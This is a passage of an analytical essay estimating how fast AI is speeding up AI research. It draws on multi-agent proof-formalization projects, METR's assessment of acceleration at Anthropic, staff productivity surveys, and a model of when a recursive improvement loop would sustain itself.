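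A proof of this kind is unusually easy to divide among agents, for three reasons that rarely hold together in AI research. The agents knew the route in advance because they were following a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s. The checker gave a definite answer on each piece, so no agent had to judge another's work or wait to see whether it was useful. Agents could also work simultaneously on steps that depended on each other. Once the team has agreed on the exact statement of a lemma, one agent can use it while another is still proving it, which isn't possible with experiments that build on each other.

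Working ahead still carried some risk, since a lemma might be false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The agents were also poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, and they finished it that evening.

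The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents and that the work took 24 days and 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents again started from a detailed plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows this blueprint, which has 108 milestones drawn from 139 books and papers. The project found 34 significant problems in the published record and had to work around one of them, but finding and repairing gaps in a known proof is still much more predictable than looking for a better way to train AI.

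Neither project gives a value for λ, because nobody repeated it with a different number of agents and everything else unchanged. The same is true of the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler (a program that translates code in the C language into instructions for a computer) for $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux kernel, but the project doesn't show whether 160 agents would have finished it ten times as fast or hardly any faster.

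Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with more agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that 1,000 agents finished it in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. If the first team had 50 agents, this was a 20-fold increase and λ would be about 0.74. But the second team also used a newer model, started with 47 lemmas from the first proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, and produced a proof only a seventh as long.

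Counting tokens instead of agents shows how unreliable that estimate is. The second team used a third as many tokens in about a ninth of the time, or only about three times as many per hour. If tokens are the right measure of research effort, λ would have to be about 2 to explain a ninefold speed-up. It is far more likely that the newer model and the head start caused much of the speed-up.

The second run also shows that ordinary hardware constraints can limit parallel work. When up to 100 agents shared one computer, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the computer ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed that limit, and a shared database let the agents claim tasks and record finished work. To measure λ, Anthropic could run the same model on the same 60 statements with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and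 record how long each team took.

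## Speed-ups observed inside AI companies

AI companies now use AI throughout their own research, so their records could help estimate the constants. But the records have no control group, and most cover either how much work AI does or how fast AI improves, not how one affects the other.

Reported measures of work done have risen sharply. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code grew from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), based on the company's securities filing, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads under human supervision, but this figure is less reliable than a count of lines because Anthropic's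 own models rated the work.

Progress has sped up much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the time horizons of public models double about every 3.6 months, compared with 4.3 months in the longer record that Tadepalli used.

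| Measure | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Daily code per Anthropic engineer | 1 (2024) | Over 45 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Pace of capability gains at Anthropic | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | 1.9 (year to October 2026) |
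| Pace of growth in time horizons | 1 (since 2023) | 1.2 (November 2026) |

The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above that trend and five points above the previous record.

### How METR measured a doubling

METR's 95% interval for the speed-up in Anthropic's model development is 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on staffing, training compute and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

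The result depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analysis choices give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders can't check the internal models' scores, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

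METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess too. Progress has sped up by a similar amount before, when AI did little research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started to build reasoning models. METR also thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

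### What 45 times as much code can mean

Even if AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, doubling the rate of overall progress would take much more than a doubling of research labour. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress comes from both software and computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does. Research labour has to increase by even more, because experiments also need chips.

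The table applies these steps to the range of METR's estimates. It assumes that software previously accounted for half of all progress, that the labour weight is 0.5, and that λ is 0.6 when the extra labour comes from more researchers.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Faster thinking needed | Or more researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
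| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 7 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 31 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times | 190 times |

Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates that labour had to become 4 to 9 times as productive to double the pace of progress. She puts the figure at perhaps 10 times now, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. That is close to the roughly 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic staff report informally.

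At METR's central estimate, it would take 31 times as many researchers to make software progress 2.8 times as fast, the figure in the table. This makes a 45-fold rise in code less puzzling. If that rise were equivalent to having 45 times as many researchers, the same constants would predict that software progress becomes 3.1 times as fast.

Other constants fit equally well. Each row of the next table lists a single cause that could explain why software progress became only 2.8 times as fast, along with the predicted pace if code output rises another tenfold.

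| Cause | Value that fits | Pace after another tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Extra researchers add little | λ = 0.27 | 5.2 times the old pace |
| Other inputs, such as experiments, are scarce | σ = 0.64, with equal weights | 3.2 times |
| Most of the new code has little value | Average line worth a sixteenth of one in 2024 | 28 times |

The three explanations give predictions that differ almost ninefold, but all of them fit the past totals for code and progress. Any mixture of the three would fit too, so those totals can't establish which is right.

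The figures also cover different periods: METR's is an average for the year to October 2026, while the 45-fold figure is for the last full quarter of that period. Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold rise by the second quarter. If the eightfold and 45-fold figures measure the same thing, most of the increase in code came too late to affect many of the models that METR assessed.

A note from METR (2026) shows that the eightfold figure is consistent with very different coding speeds. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and can now shift their time to whatever is most useful. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5), the figure implies that researchers now code 23 times as fast. If the two are easy to substitute (σ = 3), researchers code 4.2 times as fast but spend nearly all their time coding. Thomas Kwa, the note's author,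 says that others at METR disagree with its assumptions.

In this model, the eightfold rise makes researchers about three times as productive overall, whichever value of σ is right. A 45-fold rise makes them 3.7 times as productive if σ is 0.5, but 16 times as productive if σ is 3. The equations assume that none of the code is wasted. A commenter on Kwa's note points out that a company might test many more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

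### What researchers report

Surveys could avoid counting worthless code by asking people about the value of their work. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced, defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Speed can exaggerate the benefit, because people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped, or understate it if AI makes more valuable work possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

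Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about four times in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on this figure. The essay recommends surveying employees who understand exactly what each kind of speed-up means, even if the sample is not representative. This would reduce confusion, but people who have thought a lot about AI forecasting may have strong expectations about the answer.

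METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people are poor at estimating such effects. In a randomised trial in 2025, AI appeared to slow down experienced open-source developers. METR (2026) found that such trials have since become harder to run, partly because some developers no longer want to work without AI. Timing a task is also difficult when a developer runs several agents on different tasks at once.

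The share of research that Claude leads has a related weakness. A commenter on the essay about Mythos objected that Redwood Research's readers learn little from the share of work done by AI, because AI also changes what work a company does. Claude could lead a quarter of all projects because it took over existing ones, or because the company started many small projects that no person would have had time for.

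Companies also have reasons to understate or overstate their own estimates. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven progress twice as fast as before. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On the other hand, rapid progress may appeal to investors, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company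 was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues base their finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining on this condition:

r × E × K > 1

Here E is the response of research effort to AI capability, and K is the response of capability to software efficiency. Capability is defined so that its natural logarithm rises by 1 for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so E is roughly the proportional gain in research effort per point.

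They set r to 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They set K to 6.5, the slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute. Doubling software efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points to the index, if better software helps as much as an equal increase in computing power. The threshold for E is 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

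To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If AI did not help engineers at all in early 2025 and makes them four times as productive now, then:

E = ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

The three elasticities multiply to about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach that threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

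The weakest input is E, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it covers human work but not experiments. With a labour weight of one third, research effort would have risen by only 3% per point.

Another calculation also suggests a low E. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by an exponent that measures the value of better AI relative to more AI. Older studies put the exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend just over half their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. But the exponent comes from two studies of different tasks and model generations, and no company publishes the spending share.

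The conclusion also depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the estimated 9% would already exceed it. But OpenAI's figures on compute for coding suggest that research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect E to rise because more capable models can do more of the research. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points can therefore understate E's recent value. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, E over those points would be 17%, which is above the threshold.

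The newest staff reports are inconclusive because the E they imply depends on how much Anthropic's models improved. The reports rose from four times to 12 times between April and November 2026. If the models gained eight points in that time, in line with the public trend, E would be about 14%. If they gained nearly twice as many, as METR's estimate suggests, E would be about 7%.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

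The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's figures that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. They stress that such a speed-up requires employees to be far more than 1.7 times as productive.

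The estimate surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. One of their methods extrapolates how much more each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research productivity, which is close to estimating how fast E is rising. This method gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago.

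Lifland and colleagues also tried to find out which part of their earlier model was wrong. They tested changes to its parameters and structure but could not reach strong conclusions, because too many combinations of the two are consistent with a single figure for overall progress.

Their 1.7 probably overstates what AI labour could do on fixed hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but experimental compute is a separate input. Tadepalli assumes software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

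If labour and experimental compute both grew by the same factor beyond their old trends, labour would account for 55% of the extra speed, measured in logarithms. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, AI labour alone would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast. This assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with its labour, an expansion Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. If it happened, part of the present acceleration could not continue in a software intelligence explosion, where the supply of chips stays fixed.

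### Work with clear answers and work without

METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will.

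Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* partly supports them. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. But when Anthropic compared people's research decisions with Claude's, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues also find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

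A lasting gap would affect the feedback loop only if AI research needs a lot of open-ended judgement. Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Progress in narrow capabilities can sustain itself while broad ones lag, because the loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might then improve rapidly at mathematics and programming without a comparable effect elsewhere. But if finding the next major algorithm requires judgement that AI lacks, people would remain a bottleneck in AI research too.

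### What companies could publish

Companies already hold much of the data that could separate these explanations. The table draws mainly on the requests that Cunningham and colleagues make.

| Data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency gains at several scales | Growth of software efficiency, and so r |
| Research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI, over time | Growth of research effort, and the labour weight |
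| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes to research |
| Research output of teams randomly given older or newer models | E, the response of research effort to capability |
| Progress by teams with randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute | σ and λ |

An easier alternative to the last item is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the experimental compute, or twice as much of both. If the growth equation holds, doubling both makes progress 2^λ times as fast, so an answer of 1.5 would imply a λ of about 0.6. If the product of the other two answers is less than the answer for doubling both, σ would be below 1, and if it is more, σ would be above 1. Managers can probably judge a doubling better than a thousandfold increase, though they would still be guessing.

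Publishing all of this could help competitors. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could instead require companies to give officials and independent auditors standard indicators, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.
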